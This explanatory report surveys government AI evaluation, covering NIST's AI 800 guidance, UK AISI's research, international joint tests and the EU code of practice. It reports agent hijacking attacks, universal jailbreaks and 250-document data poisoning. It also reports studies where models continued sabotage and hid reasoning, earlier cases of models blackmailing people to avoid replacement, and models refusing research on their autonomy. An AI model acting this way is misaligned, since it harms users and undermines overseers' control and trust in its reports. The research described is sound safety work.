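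AISI anticipated part of this in October 2024, when it suggested testing models throughout their lives, including whenever a model in training overtook the best existing ones, after major updates, and when outsiders found new ways to draw out abilities. It described this as more sophisticated than its testing at the time. Two years later it was asking the industry to help develop the necessary practices, which could eventually inform formal standards, but was not trying to make them compulsory. Developers therefore still decide whether an outside tester sees a model before the risks begin.

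## What does NIST's guidance ask evaluators to do?

NIST asks developers and evaluators to work out how somebody could misuse a model, test whether the model would help them do it, and document the work so that others can check it. It normally publishes a draft, invites public comments and revises the text. The guidance is voluntary unless a law, contract or company policy requires it.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

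Congress previously ordered NIST to write the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The reporting rule in the 2023 executive order gave NIST's guidance more force while it was in effect.

Government purchasing may also give suppliers a reason to use the guidance. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports AI evaluation when the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, buys AI systems. Suppliers that expect such tests have a reason to run them first. Other institutes can also spread NIST's methods. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes, referred evaluators to a NIST draft for advice on testing agents. This reference makes the draft better known but doesn't prove that anyone changed a test because of it.

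### The seven objectives for misuse risk

NIST's most ambitious guidance for AI developers is NIST AI 800-1. US AISI wrote it and released the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024, the last day of the executive order's 270-day deadline. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025 and sets out seven objectives.

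| Objective | What the developer does | What it documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse risk | Forecasts the model's abilities from similar released models, and lists who might misuse it and how | Each threat, with an estimate of its likelihood and harm |
| 2. Plan to manage it | Matches each dangerous ability to safeguards | Why the safeguards should be adequate, and what happens if they aren't |
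| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Assesses the risk from hackers and insiders, and secures the model | Security measures and the results of security tests |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Tests dangerous abilities and has red teams attack the safeguards | Tasks, results and enough detail to repeat the tests |
| 5. Reduce the risk before release | Adds safeguards, then changes or delays the release if the remaining risk is too high | Evidence that the safeguards work, and the basis for the release decision |
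| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watches for misuse, protects outside researchers from legal action and pays them for finding flaws | Monitoring methods, response plans and disclosure policies |
| 7. Disclose its practices | Publishes regular reports and shares verified cases of misuse | A public report and a list of who else receives information |

The developer is supposed to begin before training the model and return to earlier objectives as it learns more. In the first draft, US AISI cited safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples, so it was partly writing down what the largest companies had already promised to do.

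### Measuring the risk from one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under Objective 1, the developer has identified a criminal group that breaks into company networks and demands ransoms. Under Objective 4, it has to find out how much the model would help that group.

The developer can start with tests that need few resources, such as capture-the-flag challenges. If the new model does worse than models anyone can already use, it probably won't help the criminals much more than those models do. If it does better, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to more demanding tests. The developer could give the model real programs with known flaws, then test whether it can move between machines on a simulated network. Failure at an essential step of the attack is good evidence that the model can't complete the whole attack,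 but success at one step is weaker evidence that it can.

The developer also has to draw out the model's full ability and allow for criminals who put in more effort than its own testers. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. NIST recommends giving the team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have, and extra help if the team has less time than an attacker would. If the team attempts a harmless substitute for the real attack, the substitute should be no harder than the real thing, because otherwise the team's failure would be weak evidence that the safeguards can stop the real attack.

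Finally, the developer has to connect the scores to real harm. US AISI gives the example of a model that automates a task taking up 20% of the time attackers spend on an operation. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so attackers can carry out 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many in the same time. If such attacks currently cost victims $1 billion a year, a starting estimate is that the model would add $250 million a year. US AISI warned that the real effect could be smaller, because new targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

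US AISI acknowledged that evaluators still lacked some of what they needed for such an assessment, and it has since worked on several of these gaps.

| What the developer needs | Position in January 2025 | Later work by AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of attacks on whole networks | Few purpose-built benchmarks | The Last Ones and Zero Energy |
| Tests of whether a model can manipulate people | Few benchmarks and immature methods | Experiments on persuasion, though not on phishing |
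| Tools for elicitation and reading transcripts | Still in development | An elicitation protocol and Inspect Scout |
| Tests of safeguards in realistic conditions | Few techniques | Measurements of how long red-teamers take to break them |
| An estimate of how much users will improve the model after release | Better methods needed | Studies of larger token budgets, which cover part of the problem |

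The draft probably did not cause this work, because AISI needed the same tools for its own tests. But the draft gave other researchers an official list of missing methods and gave developers a reason to want them.

### What critics objected to and what changed

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The science behind the advice was weak, so SIIA, a software industry association, wanted US AISI to recognise the limits of current measurement and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

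In the first draft, US AISI had asked developers to set a threshold for each threat, meaning a level of risk they would not accept. It dropped this practice in the second draft and instead asked developers to match dangerous abilities to safeguards and justify the match. It also added a note that developers might not be able to achieve every objective in full with current science. The change was more realistic, since a threshold means little if nobody can measure the risk. But it also made developers less accountable, because a company can write a justification to fit its results, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether it kept to a threshold set in advance.

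US AISI weakened other passages too. The first draft listed cancelling a release as an option if the risk was too high, but the second mentions only changing or delaying it. US AISI first told developers to rely on outside red teams that were meaningfully independent, then made independence just one factor to consider in the second draft. It also removed advice to share information with people who could publicly disclose a company's failings. NIST's announcement of the main updates mentions none of these changes.

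Another difficulty was the burden on open-weight developers, who let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can't take the model back or see how people use it, so advice about withdrawing access and monitoring users is of limited use. US AISI had acknowledged this in the first draft. In the second, it added the words "if necessary" to the heading of Objective 3 and suggested that open-weight developers work with the websites that host their models to learn about misuse. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

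US AISI also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This helps open-weight developers, who can argue that a new model adds little if a similar one is already available. Measuring marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss a gradual increase. If ten releases each raised the risk by 10%, none would look alarming by itself, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

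The first draft focused on developers and said little about other companies in the supply chain. In the second draft, US AISI added a section on eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and the public. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the addition in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked for a way to report misuse after release. The first draft already covered reports to incident databases, but only employees and contractors could use its process for raising concerns. The second draft opened that process to the public.

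### An unfinished document and its successors

Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after the second draft came out. NIST still accepted comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, and CDT (2025), a digital-rights group, was among those that responded. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Its *Guidelines* (2024) page still listed the guidance as a draft, and the centre's announcements in late November 2026 did not include a final version.

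The next documents in the series deal with measurement. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but also for people who use the results to decide what to buy. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), offers its researchers' findings on how reliable AI agents are.

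NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is a statistical research report that distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on all similar questions. The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark questions, but not once the researchers allowed for the choice of questions. A company choosing between two such models would have little reason to prefer the one with the higher score.

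The same analysis can show how tasks with similar average scores differ. A group of models scored about 83% on both of two reasoning tasks, word problems about tables and logical arguments. On the tables, each question tended to get the same result every time, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logical arguments, the models were more likely to answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, according to NIST. Repeated attempts would therefore probably help more with the logical arguments.

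*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of earlier research. It divides the monitoring of AI systems after release into six areas: whether the system works, whether the service is stable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. The gaps it identifies include poor sharing of information about incidents and too little research on detecting deceptive behaviour. It also identifies a lack of trusted guidelines, which NIST is well placed to provide.

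In November 2026 the centre returned to misuse with a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies have begun to use in place of "artificial intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that the agency has since updated, links the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026. CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

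| Document | Latest version | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, misuse risk | 15 January 2025 | Second draft, apparently never finished |
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | 30 January 2026 | First draft, comments closed 31 March |
| AI 800-3, statistical models | 19 February 2026 | Published report |
| AI 800-4, monitoring | 9 March 2026 | Published report |
| Guidance on uplift | 24 November 2026 | Draft, open for comment |

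The two finished documents are research reports, while the series' two guidelines on how to test or manage models are still drafts. Evaluators now have better advice on measuring models, but NIST has not finalized its guidance for developers on what to do if the measurements show that people could misuse a model.

NIST is also working on evaluation outside this series. In August 2026 it published a draft framework that helps organisations design their own tests in four stages (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). A month earlier it launched a programme to grade models on unreleased data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), which should make scores harder to inflate.

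The centre has also published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST had started work on incidents before July, when AISI's agents acted against real people. Raunak and Cihon (2026) outlined the problem in *AI Incident Management* at a workshop in May, prompted by the administration's AI Action Plan.

### Agent hijacking

An AI agent often reads emails, websites and files written by strangers. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the agent do something its user never asked for, such as sending out private data. In January 2025, US AISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post about how to test for this. The institute used AgentDojo, an existing set of tests from academic researchers, on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

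The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After red-teamers developed new attacks for this model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. An evaluator who used only the old attacks would have concluded that the agent was fairly secure. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 25 would have been much higher, so the agent probably resisted some attacks consistently.

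The post reported research and did not set a standard, but any test of safeguards can use its lesson that evaluators need to keep updating their attacks. US AISI built on outsiders' tests, expanding this line of research rather than creating it. CAISI has continued the work, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers competitions in which people develop new attacks on AI models.

### The research consortium

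The consortium that NIST announced in November 2023 began work in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. It was meant to help NIST develop evaluation guidance and methods. It gave NIST cheap access to expertise it could not afford to hire, and gave members an early say in methods they might later have to use.

It is hard to tell what the consortium produced. When NIST announced the second draft of AI 800-1, it credited the people who submitted public comments and did not mention the consortium. Members may have influenced the guidance privately, but outsiders cannot separate their contribution from everyone else's. NIST edited the members' terms after the change of administration in 2025 and relaunched the consortium in 2026 with a focus on innovation and adoption. NIST says the new version has six task groups on measurement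 and evaluation.

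## Which research beyond capability testing did the institutes start or enlarge?

AISI enlarged research that others had started on safety cases, safeguards, data poisoning, sabotage by AI models and persuasion. AISI came closest to creating something new when it paid theorists from other fields to work on aligning AI systems with what people intend. The US institute played a smaller part, mostly in joint tests of safeguards.

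### From measuring risks to reducing them

In March 2025 AISI announced that it would carry out and fund more research on reducing risks, because models' abilities were growing faster than the means of containing them (*How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*). AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May, covers risks in six areas in its first half, from cyber-attacks and crime to AI's influence on people's opinions, and then turns to what AISI calls solutions: safeguards against misuse, control and alignment.

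Some teams both test capabilities and do other research. The cyber team, for example, also compiles harmful and harmless requests to help developers decide what a model should refuse. A separate team works on AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model so that it can't do serious harm even if it tries.

techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reports that Leung said AISI wanted to "galvanise other research bodies". An agenda alone can't do that, and a long list of topics doesn't refute the criticism that government demand narrowed the field.

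### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) divides it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The developer writes the case, a red team looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker accepts it or sends it back.

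A test score alone is not enough to show how a model would perform in real use. A developer whose model failed 50 hacking challenges still has to explain why the model would also fail to help a novice break into a company's network.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI. It distinguished four arguments: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer's controls would stop it, the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. When AISI announced its own safety case programme that August, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their safety policies.

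AISI joined in because it expected capability tests to stop being enough. In 2024 a developer could argue that its model lacked the ability to escape human control, but it would need a different argument for a model that had the ability. AISI planned to sketch such arguments early and use the gaps in them to decide which experiments to run. Its partners included two AI developers, Apollo Research, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) presented the think tank's own argument for the method that October, and Buhl was writing for AISI by February 2025.

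In November 2024 AISI published a template, which it called a proof of concept, for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyber-attacks. Three months later it acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Researchers didn't know how to word the main claim or how to measure confidence in an argument.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers build a safety case from the first design decisions until the system's retirement, whereas most of the AI versions concentrate on whether to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made, and tests before release are only part of the evidence. They also point out that the cyber template gives evidence but no argument for its claim that a system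 poses no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack. This omission seems serious because a failed test leaves so much uncertain.

Developers may use the reasoning without the format. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how a model could tamper with the company's work, then argued that this model had no dangerous goals of that kind and couldn't deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence.

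AISI adopted the idea of safety cases and expanded research on them. Its staff helped write at least six of the 13 documents that Feakins and colleagues list, although the list deliberately includes AISI's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites a worked example on misuse that AISI staff co-wrote, which is some sign of wider use.

### Safeguards

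Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, run a second system that watches for misuse, reserve the most capable version for vetted users, and quickly fix any weaknesses that people find. AISI's safeguards team attacks these defences and reports which attacks succeed.

Researchers in universities and companies were already testing AI safeguards when AISI began. AISI's additions include AgentHarm, a public set of tests for whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks. Leading models complied surprisingly often without any jailbreak. Jailbroken agents kept their skills and could carry out harmful tasks that took several steps. According to AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have cited the tests.

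AISI's other main addition was repeated work on defences before and after release. It tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with AISI and CAISI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, respectively. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models. NIST reported that both companies had made security improvements as a result.

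AISI also worked with Gray Swan, an AI security company, on a large red-teaming exercise against agents. Beaumont reported that the exercise identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. This exercise is almost certainly the one Raconteur described, which involved 1.8 million attempts. If so, "vulnerabilities" is misleading, because the figure counts successful attacks. Thousands of them may have used the same weakness, so developers can't use the figure to work out how many separate flaws they need to fix.

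Some of the later work is closer to building defences. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models. It found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard and left other abilities largely intact. But further training might undo the protection. AISI has also kept improving its attacks. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

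AISI clearly enlarged safeguards research. It brought national security expertise to the work, and developers changed their products in response to the flaws it found. It's harder to know how many of these flaws the companies' own red teams would have found without its help.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In a data-poisoning attack, someone plants documents that teach the model to respond in a particular way to a trigger phrase. The model behaves normally until a user types the phrase. Researchers had demonstrated such "backdoors" for years, but they often assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents.

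In 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, tested how many poisoned documents in the training data it takes to compromise a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied the number of poisoned documents. About 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

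If an attack needed 0.1% of a billion documents, the attacker would have to plant a million, whereas almost anyone could publish 250. But the hidden response in the main experiments was only to produce gibberish, and the largest model was small by the standards of 2025, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak secrets or write faulty code on command.

Beaumont called the study the largest of its kind, which supports the view that it enlarged existing research. AISI's contribution to that growth is uncertain, because Anthropic had the staff and computing power to run a similar study without AISI.

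### Sabotage and other unsanctioned behaviour

AI companies increasingly use their models for research, including safety research. A model with goals of its own could do this work badly on purpose, for example by adding subtle bugs to a monitoring system. Before AISI's experiments, researchers had shown models in artificial scenarios resisting retraining and blackmailing people who planned to replace them.

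Some of AISI's own researchers were unconvinced by this evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared the research behind it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both groups of researchers attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. AISI's later experiments addressed some of these criticisms.

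For its first sabotage tests, AISI used Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, in which one AI model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. The invented results often looked fake. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulation to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research could lead to the model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone.

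They found no sabotage by three Claude models or GPT-5. An automated grader flagged some cases, but people checked a sample and found only false alarms. Two of the Claude models frequently refused to help, often when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is inconvenient for a safety team but much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researchers know about it.

In April 2026 AISI tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage (AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). If AISI had run each scenario once and the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with sabotage in 1% of tasks. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, which makes their good behaviour less reassuring.

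The new study added a second test. AISI gave each model a record of work in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotage, and observed what it did next. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning didn't match its output to the user, which concealed what it was doing. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%.

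The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this pattern troubling. The concealment is a good reason for concern, but the 7% is harder to interpret because language models tend to continue whatever text they receive. Kirk, Souly and colleagues report in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that the models rarely showed awareness that they had not written the earlier steps. The situation could still arise in practice if one model took over another's unfinished work.

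*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) examined why models do things their users haven't approved. The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could, for example, hide a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features of the situation independently and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features, such as whether humans would review the model's actions, were "strategic", meaning that they changed what a model with its own goals would gain or risk. The other six included the date and how strongly the instructions encouraged independence.

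The researchers estimated the effect of each feature on the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. If *p* is the probability, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model they fitted is:

log(odds) = *b* + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>12</sub>

Here *b* sets the starting rate and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Because the effects add on a logarithmic scale, they multiply the odds. A conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals multiplied the odds of misbehavior by about 1.5, as did giving the model an explicit goal. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), either feature alone would raise the rate to about 14%, and both together to 20%.

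Strategic and non-strategic features had about equal influence overall. In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, AISI takes this as evidence that the alarming cases in earlier research partly reflected real misalignment, but acknowledges that the even split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose. More capable models also seemed more sensitive to conflicts over goals, though this varied a lot between models.

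The method is probably more useful than the split. The models hardly ever misbehaved in early versions of the tests, so the researchers had to adjust the scenarios until they did. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat, the rate of misbehavior may fall even if the threat had no effect, because the first result was partly luck. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

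AISI expanded this research and made it more rigorous. It adopted Anthropic's Petri and some scenarios from earlier work, then added better controls, more realistic simulations and tests of unreleased models. One weakness is the research's dependence on Anthropic, which made all four models in the April sabotage study.

### Persuasion

AISI's largest experiments on people concerned political persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants discussed political issues with an AI model that tried to change their minds, and measured participants' opinions before and after the conversation. The study, published in *Science*, covered 19 models and 707 issues. Beaumont puts the sample at more than 76,000 people.

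Tailoring arguments to each person and using larger models both had fairly small effects on persuasion, although many people had worried about them. Further training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% increase would take a model that moved opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale to about 9 points.

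The most effective way to persuade people was to give them a lot of information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a problem for a developer that wants its model to be both convincing and truthful. Somebody with a fairly small model could also train it to be much more persuasive.

The results may overstate the effect outside the experiment, where people are not paid to discuss politics with a chatbot and can leave when they get bored.

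Psychologists were already studying AI persuasion. In September 2024, *Science* published an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot weakened 2,190 participants' belief in conspiracy theories. AISI enlarged the field with a sample about 35 times as large, and its researchers could compare many models and training methods in one study. Few university groups could have paid for research on that scale.

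### Money for outside researchers

AISI has also paid other people to do research through three grant programmes.

| Programme | Money and awards | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened October 2024 | Up to £200,000 each; 20 awards announced in April 2025 | Making society more resilient to AI |
| Challenge Fund, launched by March 2025 | Up to £200,000 each, for academics and non-profits | Safeguards, control and alignment |
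| Alignment Project, first awards February 2026 | £27 million in total, including partners' money; 60 projects | Alignment |

The 20 systemic safety grants cost at most £4 million. In November 2024 AISI also launched a bounty, closer to its ordinary testing work, for new tests of dangerous abilities and better scaffolding for agents. It commissioned some studies directly, such as Epoch AI's interviews with researchers about how far AI could automate AI research.

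The Alignment Project is much larger and grew out of the work on safety cases. In May 2025, AISI said its alignment team would sketch a safety case for a promising method, look for gaps in the argument, and turn those gaps into problems for specialists in other fields. It would then fund specialists who weren't yet working on alignment.

Its first example was debate, the method Irving had proposed, in which AI systems argue against each other and honest, accurate answers are supposed to win. To rely on it, a developer would have to show that training had taught the systems to debate well, that debate rewarded correct answers, that the systems would behave similarly after release, and that being right most of the time was safe enough.

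The second claim has a known gap, because a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so complicated that an honest opponent would need an impractically long time to find the flaw. Finding rules that prevent this is a problem in computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation requires, and a mathematician can work on it without knowing much about language models. AISI thought there were enough problems of this kind for ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

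The plan could fail if debate turns out to be the wrong method. One reader expected it to fail but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful to other approaches. Irving agreed it was important that some of the results not depend on debate. AISI has also defined the programme more broadly than debate, and its research areas include learning theory and reinforcement learning.

Beaumont reported that AISI's funding programmes had attracted thousands of proposals by the end of 2025. Some of the applicants would have done similar work without the money, so the systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund are best described as enlarging existing research.

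The Alignment Project has a better claim to creating new lines of research, because it deliberately recruits people who had not planned to work on alignment. It also takes their time from other research, for example if a complexity theorist spends two years on debate. The first grants are less than a year old, so the only evidence so far is the plan and the 60 awards. Published solutions from grantees with no earlier work on alignment would be stronger evidence, especially if those grantees stay in the field after their grants end.

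## How did the demand spread to other governments and private evaluators?

Other governments took up evaluation mostly through an international network that the US and UK institutes helped to set up. The EU went further and built outside testing into the rules for its AI law, which gives developers a reason to hire evaluators even if no institute asks to see their model. Government contracts have also started to support private evaluators, although the sums are small and several organisations appear in more than one contract.

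### The international network

The US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. The network's ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

At the launch, governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images of children and impersonation for fraud. The largest share for the first year, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, and only part of it was for this research. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025, so some of the money may never have reached researchers.

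In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name left out "safety", a word CAISI had dropped from its own name six months earlier. The US remained a member, and CAISI hosted the meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering authoritarian influence among CAISI's aims in the network.

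The members agreed on fairly general principles, such as that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report their uncertainty. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they did not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model. That is a large gap, because without a risk model it is hard to say what a score means for safety.

The network's first practical guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can score. It doesn't cover the harder work of evaluating agents and safeguards or running human uplift studies.

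### What the joint exercise on agents found

The network also runs joint tests, mainly to compare methods. In the first, in 2024, US AISI, AISI and Singapore's institute led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The third exercise, the network's largest, dealt with agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists nine participants, every member except the US. The cyber tests nevertheless used CAISI's version of Cybench.

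| | Fraud and leaks of private information | Cyber-attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore's institute | AISI |
| Agents | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one | Two openly released models |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 hacking challenges |
| Scoring | Human annotators, compared with two language models as judges | Success rate over ten runs of each challenge |

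In the fraud and privacy strand, some tasks were openly criminal. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or contained a trap, such as a password among the tweets the agent had to post. The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in 23%.

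Differences between languages are harder to interpret. The larger model passed 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, a gap of 15 tasks. The testers ran each task only once, and the gap is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, so it could be due to chance.

The pass rates also mix safety with competence, so a government that relied on them alone could mistake incompetence for safety. An agent that couldn't use its tools failed some ordinary tasks, but the same weakness helped it pass the tasks with hidden instructions, because it couldn't carry those out either. On private information, the smaller model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, thought the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in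 the language as their Farsi improved.

The two language models were poor judges of agents. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They were usually too lenient, and they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But the annotators didn't always agree with each other, for example on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as safe.

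In the cyber strand, AISI, the European AI Office and Australia changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's, although the detailed analysis and the summary of findings differ on which one.

One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. Doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped, because it kept repeating plans that had already failed. Higher limits did help in AISI's own studies, probably because AISI tested stronger models. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest trying a comparable model at several limits before the main test.

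Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that didn't exist. The other challenges with such problems were still solvable, but the scores may be too low.

None of these lessons was entirely new to AISI. The smaller institutes probably benefited more from the exercise, since their staff translated tasks, wrote new ones and analysed transcripts alongside people who had done such work before.

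### What the European Union requires and buys

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

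A company that signs the code must test its model and also have qualified independent evaluators assess it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. The company can skip outside evaluation if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

For the first exception, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires, among other things, that the new model score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A new frontier model will rarely qualify, so most of the work for outside evaluators will be on the kind of models the institutes already test. The second exception is more worrying because the world has only a few hundred full-time evaluators. A company could truthfully report that none was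 available, especially when demand was highest, and be excused from the duty.

The code also creates demand for evaluation science directly, by requiring evaluations to be reproducible, accurate within the test setting, and informative about behaviour outside it. Companies can show this with large enough samples, checks that test questions haven't leaked into training data, and close reading of transcripts. AISI works on the same problems, though this doesn't prove that the drafters took them from AISI. But the chairs did explicitly cite AISI's recruitment as a model, pointing to its higher pay, fast hiring and trips to California to find candidates.

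The Commission's AI Office also buys evaluations to help it monitor compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. Five lots cover particular risks, and the sixth is for software to test agents. The lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worth about €1.8 million, according to the forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

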